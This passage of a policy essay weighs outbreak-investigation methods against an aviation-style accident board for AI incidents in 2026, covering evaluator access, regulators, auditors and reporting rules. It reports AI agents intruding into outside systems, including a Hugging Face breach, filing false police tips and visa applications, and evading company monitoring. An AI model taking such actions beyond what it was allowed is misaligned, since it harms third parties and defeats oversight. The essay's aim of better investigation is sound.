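METR's terms at Anthropic have improved. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's report on its own risks. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced wider access for METR. Six METR employees now work in the company's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings.

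For the inquiry into the four intrusions, METR may also read transcripts from outside the period when they happened. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs, but any extension beyond the agreed eight weeks requires Anthropic's consent.

A company also has more reason to search its records thoroughly if it knows outsiders will check them, as the discovery of the fourth intrusion suggests. Money is less of an obstacle than it was, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, partly to investigate incidents.

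#### Government institutes and the EU AI Office

The British government set up AISI without legal powers to demand models or records from developers. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, also works through voluntary agreements. AISI could investigate the July 2026 incident quickly because it had run the test and held the records. It could not have demanded the same records from OpenAI.

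The EU AI Office comes closest to having a health department's authority. It can evaluate a model if the developer's documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, and it has the right to access source code.

The Office can also appoint independent experts to do evaluations for it. METR already gives the Office technical support, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*. The Office could therefore appoint METR, much as a state health department calls in the EIS, and METR would no longer need the developer's invitation.

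These powers still do not include a right to investigate incidents. They exist to check whether a developer complies with the Act and whether its model is dangerous, so the Office does not have to reconstruct an incident or publish what it learns. The articles on general-purpose models do not mention searching a developer's premises, and they might not cover unreleased research models.

#### The promised auditors

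Outside auditors are the newest part of the system. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the voluntary September accord that introduced them. In December the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) accepted the deadlines set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

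The companies will thus hire auditors before they are required to have the standards that the auditors would presumably check. A deeper problem, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims about safety that an auditor could verify. An audit may then depend mainly on the auditor's judgement, which outsiders cannot check.

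Incident investigators face less of this difficulty because they can often establish which systems an agent entered, and when, without a general theory of AI risk. But auditing is a different job from incident investigation. An auditor might confirm that a company has an alert system and a procedure for responding to alerts, and OpenAI had both in June. Finding out why the response failed would take an investigator with access to the staff involved.

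### Follow-up on fixes

Health investigators judge a control measure by whether people keep falling ill afterward. In Pontiac, nobody fell ill after the health department cleaned its air conditioning and reopened the building. After an AI incident, outsiders usually have only the company's description of what it changed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* is a description of this kind, published before the company had finished analysing the incidents. Anthropic later supplied some measurements. In its simulation of the malicious-package incident, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, acted harmfully in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. It also found that the safeguards in one of its released models would have blocked the first three intrusions.

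These results are encouraging, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and already knew what the incidents looked like. A better test would measure how often new incidents occur after the changes. That takes a lot of data because intrusions are rare. In July, Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs. If the rate stayed the same, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none in another 141,006 runs. Anthropic would therefore need roughly that many comparable runs without an intrusion before an outsider could be confident that the rate had fallen.

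Cutting the tests off from the internet should prevent intrusions much sooner, but it gives little evidence of whether the models have changed. To assess that, investigators would have to count attempts to leave the test environment. Each company would need to publish that count along with the number of runs, which again requires exposure figures and a stable case definition.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

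Zaheed Kara's September policy brief for GovAI makes seven recommendations for reporting laws in the EU and US states. The table lists each recommendation with the gap it would help close.

| Recommendation | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | Case definition: laws now leave out most warnings |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Case finding: many of the incidents of 2026 happened in tests |
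| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Right of entry: investigators now need the company's consent |
| Require more reliable ways of attributing agents | Verification: victims often cannot tell who ran an agent |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Records |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Case finding: companies fear that a report will be used against them |
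| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out and share the lessons | Follow-up on fixes |

Independent investigation would make the largest difference, because an investigator with legal powers could also obtain records and exposure figures. Of the recommendations, attribution would most help people outside the AI companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for days before either company knew whose they were. If agents carried a reliable identifier, a website owner could report an intrusion to the right company immediately, unless the agent had removed or disguised the identifier.

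None of the seven items on the list mentions exposure figures, although a rule on preserving data could cover them. A regulator could therefore adopt the whole list, receive many more reports, and still be unable to tell whether agents were becoming more dangerous. A common case definition would also take further work, because the EU and each state could extend their laws to near misses in different words.

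### Open models and agents

GovAI's recommendations work best when a developer runs the agent or can see what it does. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) proposes reporting rules for agents the developer can't observe. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer, so its developer may have no transcript and may never learn of an incident. An agent may also combine one company's model with another's software and run on a third company's servers.

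Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm, a program that spreads from device to device. The worm could adapt its strategy as it spread. They also report that people had released and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. About half of the downloaded agents could operate in unrestricted environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

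Matias and Zhang wrote in response to New York's RAISE Act, which covers models based on how much money and computing power went into training them. An agent running on a small model could do serious damage and still fall outside the act. They would judge risk by how independently an agent works, where people use it and which tools it has. They would also extend reporting to every company involved in supplying and running the agent, make reports cheaper to file and set standards for disclosing conflicts of interest.

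Food investigators have traced chains like this before. Goodman and colleagues describe how, in 1983, investigators traced a strain of antibiotic-resistant *Salmonella* from patients to the hamburger they had eaten, then to the meat supplier and a herd of cattle. No single company could have explained the outbreak. For an open-model agent, an investigator might start with the damaged website, then identify the server that hosted the agent, the customer who rented that server, the agent software and the model.

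Such a search would fail if someone ran the agent at home and deleted the files. It would be more likely to work for agents on rented servers, because the hosting company may have its own records. A duty to report would also be impossible to enforce on every user. Disease reporting relies instead on doctors and laboratories, because they deal with many patients, and AI reporting could start with hosting and security companies for the same reason.

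People would still have to notice some incidents themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A rule that relied only on developers' monitoring would miss many of the problems that customers and website owners notice first.

### The accident board as an alternative

Many critics would rather model AI investigations on those of transport accidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes an article by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who want Congress to create a federal body for serious AI incidents. They would model it on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every US civil aviation accident and major accidents in other forms of transport.

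The NTSB can issue subpoenas, question an aircraft operator's employees and hire outside experts. Operators must preserve wreckage and records. Arnold and Llerena would give an AI board similar powers, but with limits to protect developers. The board could open an investigation only after clearly defined events and could investigate only that incident, and the law would protect some confidential information. One agency would have priority, so that a company would not face several technical inquiries at once.

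This model suits a severe event with a known operator. After the Hugging Face breach, the most important unanswered questions were about people and decisions at one company. A team had noticed the message board in May, but it was unclear whom they had told. It was also unclear why staff let the June test continue. Answering these questions didn't require a large sample. An accident board could have questioned those employees and read their messages, but METR's terms did not include such questions.

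An accident board can also study one event in depth. A flight recorder preserves the last minutes of a flight, much as a transcript preserves an agent's actions, and investigators can combine the recording with maintenance records, training manuals and interviews. They can identify a faulty procedure without waiting for a second crash. NTSB recommendations are not binding, but the Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days to those it receives, and the board publicly tracks whether recipients have acted.

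Outbreak methods work better than accident investigation when many small events may share a cause. Few legislators would send an accident board to investigate a false police tip or an incomplete visa application. But together, these events suggest that AI agents may submit information to real institutions when a task does not clearly forbid it. To test this, an investigator would have to collect many minor cases, including cases at companies that had not noticed any.

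An outbreak investigator would also look for cases beyond the event that raised the alarm. If an accident board had examined only the breach at Hugging Face, it might have explained OpenAI's failures well without learning that Anthropic's models had entered other organisations' systems since January. The NTSB studies patterns across accidents, but a body that could open cases only after severe events, and had to limit each case to a single event, would find this harder.

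Speed also matters because an AI company may replace the model involved several times in the year or more that the NTSB usually needs to complete a major investigation. The NTSB can issue urgent recommendations earlier, but outbreak investigators routinely act on a likely cause while they are still testing it.

| Case from 2026 | Better fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Accident board | One severe event, one operator and unanswered questions about its decisions |
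| AISI's test | Accident board, on a small scale | One operator, which should not be the only investigator of its own test |
| Break-ins during Irregular's tests | Both | A comparison reveals the shared builder; a close study can show how internet access stayed open |
| Meta and Google break-ins | Outbreak methods first | Too little is public to know whether they share a cause with the others |
| Visa applications and false police tip | Outbreak methods | Minor events that may reflect a wider habit |
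| Chatbots' harmful responses about self-harm | Outbreak methods, with close study of some deaths | Investigators need rates across millions of conversations |

The accident board's greatest advantage is its legal power over evidence, which outbreak investigators could use just as well. Its method is a weaker reason to prefer it, because most of the incidents found in 2026 were small. Health and criminal investigators already combine approaches when they suspect a deliberate attack. New York City's health department, for example, drew up a protocol with the police and the FBI for interviewing patients jointly. An AI agency could likewise keep a line list of minor events and carry out full accident investigations of severe ones.

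### Too many reports

Regulators could receive more reports than they can read. Sidhu and colleagues warn that many alerts create heavy work for the people who check them. Public health agencies have the same problem. Goodman and colleagues describe automated surveillance systems that detect unusual patterns when there is no real threat, and every field investigation takes staff away from other work.

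Health departments cope by deciding separately whether to accept a report and whether to investigate it. If an AI agency received 500 reports a year and spent two hours on an initial assessment of each, the assessments would take 1,000 hours, about half of one person's working year. If 25 of the reports justified an inquiry the size of METR's at OpenAI, with three people working for six days, the inquiries would take another 450 person-days, or about a year's work for two people. Inquiries ten times as long would need about 20 people.

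That is a substantial team, but much smaller than the EIS. The estimate would be too low if companies reported thousands of near misses a year. An agency could start by requiring companies to report confirmed AI actions on outside systems and letting them report near misses voluntarily. It could then require near-miss reports once it knew how many to expect.

### Protection for companies that report

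A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences if it reports an incident promptly and honestly, but companies could use it to escape responsibility. If a report had given OpenAI immunity for everything connected with the Hugging Face breach, California could not have sued the company over its safeguards. With immunity that broad, a careless developer might count on reporting to protect it from liability.

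American aviation offers narrower protections. Courts may not use an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but the people suing can still rely on the underlying facts. Pilots who report their own mistakes to a confidential NASA system within ten days usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, though not for a crime or an accident.

An AI safe harbour could likewise stop a regulator from using the report itself against the company, while still letting prosecutors obtain the transcripts and staff messages. The company would still have to tell the organisations its agents had affected, and it would lose the protection if it had hidden evidence, reported late or ignored an earlier warning.

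Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, which supports trying some form of protection for companies that report. It is uncertain how much protection would help, since Anthropic published unflattering findings without any. GovAI recommends a pilot, which a regulator could use to see whether reports arrive sooner and contain more detail.

### Findings that could help attackers

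A detailed account of an incident can show criminals how to repeat it. For example, publishing the weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring would have been reckless until the company had fixed them. Anthropic gives the same reason for keeping some of its safety information private.

Security researchers usually report a software flaw to the software's maker first and publish the details after it is fixed. AI investigators could similarly publish the dates, the models, the number of cases and the general cause within weeks, and send the technical details in confidence to other developers whose models might have the same weakness. It may be safe to publish some full records quite early, as Anthropic did with the transcript of the malicious-package run.

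Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, but these deserve less weight in an incident investigation. When Anthropic redacted commercially sensitive evidence from the assessment of its research speed, METR could not overrule the redactions. An investigator with legal authority could decide which details would help an attacker and require the company to justify withholding the rest.
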